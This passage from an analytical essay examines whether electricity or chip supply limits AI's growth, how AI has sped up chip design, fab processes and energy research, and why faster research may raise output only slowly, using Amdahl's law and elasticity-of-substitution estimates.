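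The existing grid could also supply more data centres if they agreed to use less power at times. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so the grid has spare capacity the rest of the time. A Duke University study, described in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, found that the American grid could serve another 76 GW of data centres if they cut their annual use by 0.25%, equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours. They could run on batteries or generators during those hours, or postpone some of the computing. The essay estimates that 76 GW would cover AI's growth only until about 2028 if the industry expands very quickly. PJM, which operates the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, is making such cuts compulsory for some data centres. In an emergency, it will cut off those without their own power supply before it cuts off households.

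Batteries can already supply a large share of a grid's demand at times. On the evening of 9 July 2026, California's batteries delivered a record 12.99 GW and covered 44% of demand, according to *6 Records Solar and Storage Have Crushed* (2026), an article from SEIA, the American solar industry's association. But batteries only store electricity, so a data centre without a grid connection also needs a power source to charge them.

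### A 1 GW data centre on solar power

Suppose a company wants to run a data centre in the deserts of the American Southwest on solar power alone. The data centre draws a constant 1 GW, including cooling, so it needs 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. The solar panels turn to follow the sun and produce an average of 25% of their maximum output over a year, but only 18% in December. On a December day, batteries have to supply the data centre for 16 hours, and they lose 10% of the electricity that goes into them.

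The batteries must deliver 16 GWh each night, so the panels must put in 16 / 0.9, or about 17.8 GWh. The data centre uses another 8 GWh directly during the day, for a total of 25.8 GWh. One gigawatt of panels produces 0.18 × 24, or about 4.3 GWh, on an average December day. The company therefore needs about 6 GW of panels, or ten million panels of 600 watts each. At the annual average of 25%, it would need only 4.3 GW, so designing for winter makes the plant about 40% larger. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives 4 to 7 GW.

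California's batteries, discharging at their record rate, would deliver 16 GWh in about an hour and a quarter. That much storage would get the data centre through only a normal night. If clouds cut the panels' output to a third for one December day, the data centre would be short of about another 17 GWh. The company could double its batteries, or keep some gas generators for the few days a year when it needs them. The generators would probably be cheaper, but the site would no longer run on solar power alone.

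The essay estimates that such a data centre would need about 20,000 acres (81 square kilometres) of land and 30,000 workers, assuming panels that follow the sun. Fixed panels can stand much closer together and are quicker to install, so they might need only 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers, although the company would have to buy more panels because each one produces less. Solar plants take one to two years to build, so this could be faster than waiting for the grid, especially if the company uses a design that crews can repeat.

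### The United States and China

According to the essay, China makes about 1,000 GW of panels a year, so it could supply the 6 GW for this data centre in just over two days. American factories make about 20 GW a year, so they would need almost four months, and they import the cells inside the panels from China.

China also builds power plants much faster. Its generating capacity grew by about 540 GW in 2025, according to the National Energy Administration, while the United States added about 53 GW. Most of China's additions were solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt of capacity than gas or nuclear plants. But China's electricity generation has grown more than ten times as fast as America's, and it is now more than twice as large. State Grid, the main Chinese grid company, built a 3,300-kilometre transmission line from Xinjiang to eastern China in about three years, starting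 in 2016.

Chinese engineers use much the same solar panels, transformers and power lines as American engineers, so physics doesn't require a five-year wait for a grid connection or 17 years of preparation for a power line. China has more factories and experienced crews, and a state-owned company there can plan power plants and lines together. Chinese residents also have fewer ways to stop a project. American electricity demand grew little for more than 20 years, so American manufacturers had little reason to expand.

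The United States might still be unable to match China's pace next year. New rules could shorten a queue quickly, but a shortage of transformer factories is a physical limit until more are built. We also can't infer much from China about how fast the supply of large gas turbines could grow, because its expansion relies mostly on other technologies. Texas is a better guide to what new rules alone could achieve, because it has the same suppliers and wages as its neighbours.

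### Did power or chips limit AI more in 2026?

Gallino calls energy infrastructure the "binding constraint" on AI. His main evidence is PJM's auction of December 2025, in which suppliers offered capacity for the year starting in June 2027. For the first time, PJM could not buy enough to meet its reserve target, falling almost 6,600 MW short. Data centres accounted for 94% of the expected growth in demand. He adds that they are likely to increase PJM's demand by 5 to 7 GW a year, while only 2 to 3 GW of new generation comes online.

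Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that the company was already short of finished buildings with power, and so might have chips in stock that it could not plug in.

Others think chips are the tighter limit, since TSMC has sold all its wafers. If power had been, AI companies across the industry should have been ordering fewer chips instead of asking for more. The essay also argues that AI companies can afford to pay double for electricity that arrives on time, because power generation makes up only about 7% of the cost of a data centre, while chips make up 60% to 70%. Paying more wouldn't get them more wafers, since TSMC has no spare machines to run.

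A rough calculation also suggests that chips are the tighter limit. AI companies were due to receive about 600,000 of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2026. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, each wafer yields about 6.4 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, so 600,000 would yield about 3.8 million. If each processor needs 3.5 kilowatts, including its share of other equipment and cooling, they would need about 13 GW in total. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy alone make about 35 GW of gas turbines a year, and the Duke study found room for 76 GW on the American grid. That would be enough power for 2026's chips, but other buyers have already reserved most of the turbines, and the spare grid capacity may be far from any data centre.

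Chips were therefore probably the tighter limit for the whole industry in 2026, while a shortage of power delayed particular companies and sites. The two sides are partly arguing about different years, because PJM's shortfall is for 2027 and 2028. Some of the projects in PJM's demand forecast may also never go ahead. China had the opposite problem to Microsoft's. It had plenty of electricity, but the research firm SemiAnalysis projected that its AI chip shipments would fall in 2026 for lack of high-bandwidth memory.

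The order of these limits could soon change. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an industry forum in October said American data centres are now limited by power, construction speed and funding as well as chips. If AI's share of N3 wafers rises to 86% in 2027, as Chiam and colleagues expect, that year's processors will need about 19 GW instead of 13. A company that orders a large turbine today to power them will get it in 2029 at the earliest.

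## What has AI already sped up in chip and energy research?

AI's clearest gains so far have come before manufacturing begins. The evidence is best for chip design, because engineers can test most of a design in software before a fab makes anything, and several companies have published figures. Results in fabs and energy research are more scattered, and many are only faster studies or promising laboratory samples.

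### How a model improves a circuit

In November 2026, OpenAI published results from a chip collaboration with AMD and from its work on Jalapeño, its own chip for inference (running trained AI models). OpenAI started using its models on Jalapeño's circuits in early 2025. It estimates that the models' changes reduced the standard-cell area of the chip's matrix unit by about 10% and that of its vector unit by about 13%, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report. Standard cells are the small, ready-made logic blocks that designers use to build a chip. The matrix unit does the large multiplications that make up most of an AI model's work, and the vector unit handles simpler operations on lists of numbers.

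Engineers describe a circuit in code, which design software then translates into standard cells. The code specifies registers, which store data, and the logic that processes data between one register and the next. The registers store new values at each tick of a clock, so the logic between two registers has to finish within one clock cycle. The design software can simplify this logic, but it can do little to move the registers or reorganise the calculation, because the code fixes both. A language model can change both by rewriting the code.

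郑 (2026), in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, explains this with a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products. Adding the products one by one takes 15 additions in a row. Adding them in pairs leaves eight sums, then four, two and one, so the same 15 additions finish in four rounds. The designer also has to choose where to put registers. After the first round, they would have to hold eight 17-bit sums, or 136 bits. After the third, they would hold only two 19-bit sums, or 38 bits, but the signals would have to pass through three adders in one clock cycle, which may take too long.

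OpenAI's models made changes of this type throughout Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits. One multiplier became about 15% smaller and now gives its result after one clock cycle instead of two. An adder became 15% smaller at the same speed. OpenAI confirmed the improvements in tests of the real chip, but it has not published the circuits, so outsiders can't see exactly what changed inside the multiplier.

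### How tools check each rewrite

A smaller circuit is useless if it sometimes loses data. Suppose a model removes a register between two parts of a chip. That register may also have held results while the next part was busy. Without it, the circuit could pass every test in which data flows steadily, then overwrite a result the first time the next part pauses.

Comparing answers for a few sample inputs would miss some serious errors, so engineers can use a stricter method called sequential equivalence checking. Software starts the old and new circuits from a valid reset state and tries to prove that both meet the same requirements for every permitted sequence of inputs. Sometimes the circuits have too many possible states, and the software runs out of time before it reaches an answer.

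In the AMD project, the model rewrote the code and then used design tools from Synopsys, one of the main suppliers of such software, to check that each change preserved the circuit's behaviour. The tools also estimated power use, speed and area. 郑 points out that OpenAI has not said which proofs it relied on or how many versions the model tried.

Some gains disappear when the software arranges the cells on the chip and wires them together. For example, two parts of a circuit that never work at the same time could share one adder. This saves cells, but data from the more distant part has to travel further and pass through an extra switch, which may slow down the whole circuit. Checking whether a gain survives can take days, according to 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. A model can write a new version in minutes, so checking soon takes up most of the time.

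### What AMD gained

GPUs are the most common type of AI chip. OpenAI's models improved circuits in AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. AMD's engineers had already spent years improving these circuits, and at that stage even a 1% or 2% gain normally takes a lot of work. OpenAI says the two companies made about a year's worth of progress on the circuits in less than five months. AMD could launch a product sooner only if the rest of the design were also ready earlier.

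The 14% is the best result for part of a chip, and gains on important parts of AMD's next flagship CPU were below 10%. OpenAI has not said how much of the 14% came from power, speed or area. Nobody has published measurements from a finished AMD chip with these changes.

AMD's decisions are more convincing than the percentages. It included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing, and added others to the design files for later versions. A single design error can cost a chip company more than ten million dollars and delay the chip by several months, so AMD had good reason to check the changes carefully.

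A smaller circuit can also increase the supply of computing power. Suppose the matrix unit takes up 40% of a chip and the vector unit 10%. Shrinking them by 10% and 13% respectively would make the chip 5.3% smaller, so each wafer would hold about 5.6% more chips. The true figure would be lower, because both units also contain memory and wiring that the changes may not shrink. OpenAI instead used the saved space to fit more computing into each Jalapeño chip. Either way, the fab produces more computing power with the same machines, but only on wafers it starts after the new design is ready.

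### A processor core from a written specification

OpenAI also tested how well its models could design a whole processor core, the part of a processor that carries out instructions. It chose PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small cores that use the open RISC-V instruction set. In one task, the models had to make the existing code faster. In the other, they had to design the core from only a written specification and a template for the connections.

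The test had 9,881 scored runs. A design got no points if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the area of the original core. Otherwise, its score depended on its estimated clock speed and on how many instructions it completed per clock cycle in programs the model had not seen. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score for improving both cores, with about 112,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous model.

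All five models scored higher when they started from the specification. This may be partly because a new core could leave out some of the original's extra instructions, or the counters that engineers use to measure its performance. The limit on area was also generous, and OpenAI did not check the clock speed after wiring. The results show that a model can design a working core, but a commercial core would have to meet more requirements.

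Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that an agent from the start-up Verkor took 12 hours to turn a specification for a RISC-V core into a layout file, the kind of file mask makers work from. AI processors are far larger, and most of the difficulty in designing them lies in getting their many parts to work together.

### Jalapeño's nine months

OpenAI took nine months to get its Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out, when a company sends the finished design to the fab (OpenAI, 2026). It believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its type. The table shows the timeline of the whole project. Most of the dates come from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis published by SemiAnalysis. Some dates are approximate.

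| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the first team and early work | Mid-2024 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| Initial design to tape-out | Early 2025 to November 2025 | 9 months |
| Tape-out to first chips in the laboratory | November 2025 to about May 2026 | About 6 months |
| Tests and first small deployment | May 2026 to the end of 2026 | About 7 months |
| Growing production | 2027, with most chips late in the year | About 12 months |

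Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems in 2026. The company will therefore get most of its first Jalapeño chips about two years after tape-out.

Experts interviewed for the 虎嗅网 article said a complex chip takes about two years to design, of which writing and checking the code can take 12 to 14 months. Jalapeño seems more than a year faster, but if the two years include planning and early work, it is fairer to compare them with the 16 months from Jalapeño's first hiring to tape-out.

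AI also wasn't the only reason for the speed. OpenAI credits both its own models and its close work with Broadcom, which turned the design into a manufacturable chip. The analyst firm Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* stresses Broadcom's long experience with packaging and earlier AI chips. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also mention OpenAI's large budget, pragmatic choices and strong team.

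Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the most specific estimate when he told Business Insider that the models took weeks off the chip's schedule (*Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, 2026). He said they had started from components that engineers had already optimised. The models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so a similar project starting now could save more time.

AI made a larger difference once the chips were back from the fab. A new chip needs kernels, small programs that carry out each operation of an AI model on the chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the team used the company's coding agent, Codex, to get three AI models running at high performance within two months, though it had not originally planned for those models. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8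 times faster than code by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw the chip's throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks. Such gains need no additional wafers, and engineers can install new software on chips already in use.

Jalapeño also does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia Blackwell systems that OpenAI compared it with, which matters to a company short of electricity. Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison and find that Jalapeño beats it on output per megawatt too. Most of this advantage probably comes from the chip's overall architecture, and OpenAI has not said how much its models contributed to that architecture.

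### AI agents in design software

Most chip companies will get such AI through their design software. They could save the most time on verification, or checking that a design does what it should. Verification takes about 60% of engineering time, and writing the circuit code another 25%, according to a report by the start-up ChipAgents.

In July 2026, Synopsys (2026) demonstrated an agent that plans tests, runs them and traces the causes of failures. It produced checked circuit code up to 50 times faster than Synopsys' traditional process, and its tests covered 20% more of the design's behaviour. Synopsys reported that a related agent, which finds and fixes errors, cut the time for each round of debugging by 25% to 40% in early evaluations, saving "many weeks" of engineering work. Although the two speedups measure different things, the debugging figure seems a better guide to what customers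 can expect today, because the 50-fold figure is the best result from a demonstration. Customers, including AMD, were still evaluating the agents.

The agents from all three major suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, still depend on conventional software for checks, according to *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026). OpenAI and Synopsys want to go further with GPT-Synopsys, announced on 30 September, which they will train to operate Synopsys' tools like an expert engineer. Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys* describes early work with leading chip companies.

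Chip companies adopt these tools cautiously because mistakes are expensive. According to the 虎嗅网 article, a typical trial involves fewer than ten engineers and lasts 12 to 18 months before the company decides whether to expand it. But interest is growing quickly, and by July 2026 more than 120 semiconductor companies had ChipAgents' software, including Micron and MediaTek.

### Inside the fab

Once a chip design is finished, the manufacturer has to calculate the patterns for its photomasks. Light spreads around such fine patterns, so the shapes on the mask must differ from those wanted on the wafer. When Nvidia introduced its cuLitho software for this calculation in 2023, it expected a mask that took two weeks to compute to be ready overnight. TSMC began using cuLitho in production in 2024, and Nvidia reported speed-ups of 45 to 60 times in TSMC's tests. Most of this came from using GPUs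 instead of ordinary processors, but Nvidia said that AI could double the speed again. A new chip could therefore reach its first wafer up to two weeks sooner, but the time in the fab would stay the same.

GPUs have also sped up simulations of new materials for chips. Applied Materials can run some quantum chemistry simulations up to 30 times faster, according to Synopsys. These simulations help researchers choose what to test, but they still have to run the tests on real wafers.

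AI can reduce the number of those tests. To etch a hole of the right shape, for example, engineers have to set a machine's gas flows, pressure, power and temperature, and every trial costs money. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research turned this task into a simulated game. Human experts made faster progress at the start, while algorithms were better at the final adjustments. When an expert began and an algorithm took over, they reached the target at about half the cost of the best expert alone. Algorithms that started from nothing usually did worse than that expert. These results come from a simulation of one of the thousands of process steps needed to make a chip.

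Measuring every wafer after every step would slow a fab's production, so engineers usually measure a sample. SK Hynix uses software from Gauss Labs in production to predict the thickness and other properties of the films on the remaining wafers from the machine's sensor data. The fab can then correct the machine's settings sooner to keep the films more even, so that fewer chips fail. Gauss Labs reported in 2023 that this had reduced process variation by 21.5% on average and had also improved yield, though it didn't say by how much.

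Chipmakers also use AI to sort microscope images of defects. A scratch suggests a problem with handling, for example, while a flaw in the same place on every chip may come from the mask. Faster sorting lets engineers fix the cause before many more wafers pass through the faulty step. But outsiders can't easily tell how much this has raised output, because manufacturers treat detailed yield data as trade secrets.

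### Grid studies and permits

In energy, software has shortened some grid studies. The software company Pearl Street reported that its program SUGAR took about ten days to reproduce a study that had originally taken nearly two years. The study identified the upgrades needed to connect new power plants to the grid run by MISO, which covers much of the central United States. SUGAR relies more on mathematical optimisation than on modern AI, and it had the benefit of data that people had already collected for the original study. Even so, much of the original delay evidently came from manual work that a computer can do.

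Google and the grid operator PJM announced a similar project in 2025. They want to use AI to check applications for missing information and to combine dozens of PJM's databases and tools into one model of the grid. If all of this works, it could shorten the wait for a connection agreement by a year or more. The developer would still have to build the plant, and the utility any necessary upgrades.

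AI is also starting to draft nuclear licence applications. In 2025, Idaho National Laboratory began using Microsoft's software to assemble the engineering and safety reports that a nuclear plant needs for its permits. The software collects information from existing documents and drafts the text, which people then check. It doesn't carry out the safety analysis.

The last large reactors to start up in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, give an idea of how much time this could save. The plant's owners applied for a licence for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it almost four years later, in February 2012. The first reactor entered commercial operation in July 2023, more than eleven years after the licence was granted. AI could have shortened the licensing period considerably, especially if the regulator had used it too, but a faster application would not have solved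 the problems that delayed construction.

### Fusion control

In a tokamak, one of the main types of fusion reactor, magnets hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles hotter than the centre of the sun. The plasma can become unstable within a fraction of a second. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave and colleagues trained an AI controller in a simulator and then let it run a real tokamak in Switzerland. It adjusted 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second and held the plasma in several different shapes. The method used one controller in place of the several that engineers usually design for separate tasks.

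Two years later, Seo and colleagues used AI on a tokamak in San Diego to prevent a disturbance that can end an experiment. Their system predicted the disturbance up to 300 milliseconds in advance and changed the heating and the plasma's shape to avoid it. Researchers who lose fewer experiments can learn more from each day on the machine, which matters because many teams share it. Neither tokamak generates electricity. A commercial fusion plant would also need materials that survive years of radiation and a way to produce its own fuel, and better control solves neither problem.

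### New materials and automated laboratories

AI can suggest new materials much faster than people can make them. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and judged about 380,000 of them to be stable. Other researchers had already made 736 of these independently. The materials scientists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful. Many closely resembled known materials, and others contained rare radioactive elements that manufacturers would not want to use.

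Automated laboratories are designed to speed up the next stage, making the materials. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the results with X-rays. Software then compares the X-ray pattern with the expected one and, if necessary, chooses a new recipe. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the laboratory made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. A human researcher might have needed months for the same number of attempts.

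Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. The software's analysis of the X-ray patterns was often wrong. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms are arranged less regularly than the analysis had indicated. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples more carefully, but defended the laboratory's ability to make compounds without human help. The dispute does not change how fast the robots worked, but it suggests that identifying the compounds was harder to automate than making them. The AI models of 2026 may well be better at identifying them.

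A widely reported 2024 study of AI in industrial research should not count as evidence, because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the results. The study, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an MIT doctoral student, claimed that scientists at one company discovered 44% more materials with the help of AI.

Some projects have gone from a computer search to a working device. Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory searched 32 million possible materials for a battery electrolyte, the substance through which charged particles move between a battery's two ends. AI and conventional simulations reduced the list to 18 within about 80 hours of computing. The researchers then made one of the 18, which replaces up to 70% of the lithium with sodium, and used it in a small battery that could light a bulb. The project took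 less than nine months.

Wu and colleagues (2024) used AI to find better molecules for the layer that carries positive charge out of a perovskite solar cell, a newer type of cell that could be cheaper than silicon. They started from about a million possible molecules and needed only about 150 targeted experiments. Their best cell converted 26.2% of the light into electricity, about two percentage points more than their reference cell.

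Both projects shortened the search for a candidate, probably by years. They ended with small laboratory devices, and earlier energy technologies took 10 to 30 years to go from that stage to commercial sale. A battery maker would still have to show that the new electrolyte survives thousands of charging cycles, then learn to produce it by the tonne. A solar manufacturer would have to show that perovskite cells, which tend to degrade in heat and moisture, can last the 25 years or more that buyers expect from panels.

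## Why might much faster research change output only slowly?

AI can shorten the search for a better circuit or battery material, but factories still have to make it. For this reason, an engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States expects chip supply to grow only a little faster, even if AI could do all computer work from tomorrow at ten times human speed. In an online post, the engineer estimates that the world's capacity for advanced chips (the 7-nanometre generation and newer) would then grow by 16.8% to 18.2% a year over the next two to three years, compared with the 14% that the industry association SEMI projects without such AI.

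Over three years, growth of 14% a year adds up to 48%, and the faster rates add up to 59% and 65%. At the end of the third year, the world could therefore make about 8% to 11% more advanced chips than without the AI, which would do little to end a shortage.

The engineer got the two rates by multiplying 14% by 1.2 and 1.3. The uplift of 20% to 30% is the engineer's own estimate, based on more than three years of building AI for fabs, and the engineer admits that it is ultimately a guess. The engineer did not derive it from the individual bottlenecks. The post also gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines per quarter in one place and per year in another. The yearly figure is correct, and the error doesn't affect the result because the calculation doesn't use the number of machines.

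The 14% may already be too low. ASML estimates that the EUV machines it ships in 2027 will add about 45% more wafer capacity than those it ships in 2026. If the 2026 machines raise total capacity by 14%, the 2027 machines will raise it by almost 18%. Ordinary orders would then produce about as much extra growth as the engineer expects from AI. New processes may use up some of that capacity by sending each wafer through the EUV machine more often, but the comparison suggests that a 20% to 30% change in the growth rate is well within existing variation.

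### Why the engineer expects so little

The engineer agrees that AI would transform the office side of chipmaking. It could plan fabs, trace the causes of defects and do the work of process engineers a hundred or a thousand times faster. But ASML's suppliers would still need time to expand production, and ASML would still need four or five months to assemble an EUV machine, or seven to nine months including installation in a fab.

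ASML's recent plans show that output can sometimes grow without new buildings. The company found a way to raise production from 65 machines a year to 110 in its existing clean rooms. AI might find such improvements sooner, and at every supplier at once. Raising output would be harder at suppliers that have already filled their buildings, such as Zeiss, which needed more than four years to expand its main site.

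The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little even if they worked perfectly, perhaps 1% more output and slightly less scrap. The machines that already handle the wafers are more reliable than a general-purpose robot would be, so robots could take over little except repairs. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could ruin a very expensive machine, so fabs would test robots for months before trusting them with repairs. Fabs are short of technicians, but they can train beginners in 8 to 10 weeks and fully qualified technicians in about two years, which the engineer considers faster than producing millions of robots.

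This argument is convincing for a fab that already runs, but much less so for building new fabs and machines, where people still do most of the physical work. Capable robots could have eased the shortage of installers that delayed TSMC's first Arizona fab, and they could also help build the factories that make optics, lasers and transformers. But the engineer's estimate covers only two to three years, which is probably too short for robots to do much of this.

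### Learning from real wafers

According to the Samsung engineer, leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years of trial runs to bring a new process to a good yield, and faster analysis can't replace those runs. A change at step 50 may cause a defect only at step 350. Some causes don't show up in a machine's sensor data, and some defects appear only when the fab processes a thousand wafers a day.

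A made-up example shows how much time AI could still save. Suppose engineers need six rounds of experiments, each based on the results of the previous one. In each round, the wafers spend three months in the fab, and the engineers then spend a month analysing them and planning the next round, so all six rounds take 24 months. If AI does the analysis and planning ten times faster, each round takes 3.1 months and the programme takes 18.6. If AI also chooses the experiments so well that three rounds are enough, the programme takes 9.3 months.

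Choosing better experiments could therefore save more time than analysing them faster. Lam Research saw this kind of benefit in its simulated etching task. Nobody has shown it for a complete process with thousands of steps, but AI that had studied the records of every earlier process might recognise many problems after one round instead of three.

Engineers can also run more experiments in parallel by giving each wafer in a batch slightly different settings. This uses fab time that could have produced chips for customers, which is expensive when every wafer has a buyer. It also can't replace experiments that depend on the results of earlier ones. If a pump is contaminating the wafers and nobody suspects it, a thousand parallel tests of other settings won't fix the problem.

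Simulation could replace some test wafers even if it is imperfect. If it correctly rules out half of the bad ideas, the fab can use its test wafers on the remaining ideas. The engineer doubts that anyone can simulate a whole process accurately, since this would take a nearly perfect model of thousands of interacting steps, including quantum effects. Simulation would help least with defects that nobody has seen before, because the model would have to include their cause.

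### How much time faster desk work can save

Every project has some stages that AI could do at a desk and some that it could not. Let *s* be the share of the lead time that goes to desk work, and suppose AI does this work *k* times faster. The physical stages still take a share of 1 − *s*, and the desk work now takes *s*/*k*. The new lead time, as a fraction of the old one, is therefore

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*.

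Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law. For example, if a fab takes 4.5 years, as TSMC's first in Arizona did, and 30% of that time is desk work, then *s* = 0.3. With *k* = 10, the fraction is 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73, so the project takes about 3.3 years. AI that finished the desk work instantly would save only another seven weeks. The table shows the same project with other shares of desk work.

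| Share of desk work | Desk work ten times faster | Desk work instant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 30% | 3.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 2.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 80% | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |

The Arizona fab probably belongs near the top of the table, since design, contracts and permits took only about a year before construction began. Chip design belongs near the bottom, which helps explain why AI's gains there have been so much larger. But *s* is easy to overestimate. Much of the SunZia power line's 17-year preparation, for example, was spent waiting for consent rather than on desk work. The formula also assumes that desk work and physical work don't overlap. If engineers finish some drawings while builders are pouring the foundations, speeding up those drawings may save no time.

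The weak point of the argument is the assumption that physical work continues at its old pace. If AI makes the physical stages *m* times faster, their share becomes (1 − *s*)/*m*. With *m* = 1.5 and the other values unchanged, the fab takes 2.2 years instead of 3.3. For a fab, this modest speedup in physical work would save far more time than another tenfold speedup in design. A speedup of this size seems possible, because TSMC already builds faster in Taiwan than in Arizona, and AI could help with planning and on-site guidance.

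Even this would not speed up some physical steps. The Samsung engineer points out that concrete often needs about a month to reach its full strength, and that some faults in new equipment appear only after it has run for weeks or months. But no single such wait explains why a project takes 4.5 years. A company with enough space and money can also let ten foundations harden or test a hundred machines at once, so these waits delay the first output more than they limit later growth.

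### When experiments limit research

The physical work described so far comes mostly after the research. But research itself needs experiments, and these may limit how much even a huge number of AI researchers can discover. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. If σ is zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. If σ is one or higher, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments.

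A common formula for research output *Y* combines experiments *E* and thinking *T* with equal weights:

*Y* = (½*E*^ρ + ½*T*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If *E*, *T* and *Y* all equal 1 today and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and, with *E* held at 1, the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(½ + ½/*T*). As *T* grows without limit, ½/*T* approaches 0 and *Y* approaches 2, so unlimited thinking would at most double the pace of research.

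If σ is 0.8, then ρ is −0.25 and 1/ρ is −4. The term with *T* again shrinks toward zero, and *Y* approaches (½)^(−4), or 16. For any elasticity σ below one, the ceiling on *Y* is 2 to the power σ/(1 − σ).

| Amount of thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 times today's | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5 | 16 |

Ten times as much thinking speeds up research roughly two- to threefold in all three columns. The elasticity makes a large difference only when AI supplies hundreds or thousands of times as much thinking as people do today.

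The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) finds, based on a survey of universities, that equipment makes up only 3% to 20% of research spending in American science and engineering fields. If experiments get a weight of 20% instead of 50%, the ceiling rises from 2 to 5 at an elasticity of 0.5, and from 16 to 625 at 0.8. But process research in a fab needs some of the most expensive machines in the world, so university departments are a poor model for it, and equal weights may be about right.

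### What the evidence says about the elasticity

The closest estimate for research in general comes from Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*. They measured American research output from 1968 to 2019 by patent applications and compared it with the number of researchers and the stock of research capital. They found an elasticity of substitution between researchers and capital of 0.7 to 0.8, which gives a ceiling of 5 to 16 times current output if the two inputs have equal weights. They conclude that a lack of sophisticated equipment has held researchers back more than a lack of good ideas has. The estimate covers the whole American economy, so chip research may differ, and patents vary widely in importance.

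Models of AI and economic growth usually assume a lower number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.67 for such models and uses 0.61, which would mean a ceiling of about three. The models base these values on how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, so they aren't separate evidence about research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied AI research itself, where experiments run on chips. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. When they count total computing power, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that researchers and computing can easily replace each other.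 But AI models also grew, so an experiment near the size of the largest models needed more computing power. When they count such experiments instead, the estimate falls to about zero, which implies that researchers and computing can hardly replace each other.

The two results support opposite conclusions, and the data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, because they had a figure for only one company in one year.

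Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists several reasons to distrust the low estimated ceilings. Most estimates come from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varied only about twofold, while AI could change it by a factor of thousands. The data also show what happened when companies hired more workers, whereas AI could supply smarter, faster-thinking workers. In a survey the paper cites, AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

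The equal-weights formula treats both inputs alike, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited experiments with today's researchers would also only double the pace of research. This is hard to believe of fields where better instruments and computers have made new kinds of research possible. The formula may work well for small changes but fail for the very large ones that matter here.

Forethought thinks the elasticity in AI research probably lies between 0.83 and 1, with a ceiling of at least 32. It is less optimistic about manufacturing. AI researchers can test an idea on a small model before a large one, but Forethought sees no clear equivalent in a factory. For example, the Samsung engineer said that some defects appear only at a thousand wafers a day. Estimates near 0.7 or 0.8 therefore seem more suitable for chip manufacturing than Forethought's range.

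People freed from desk work could run more experiments. Tadepalli's model includes this effect, because human researchers move to the tasks that AI can't do. At an elasticity of 0.5, if AI took over half of all research tasks and did unlimited amounts of them, this move would raise the ceiling from twofold to fourfold, because twice as many people would work on each of the other tasks. In a fab, however, access to EUV machines may limit the experiments, in which case extra staff would not help.

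### Whether enormous effort can make up for this

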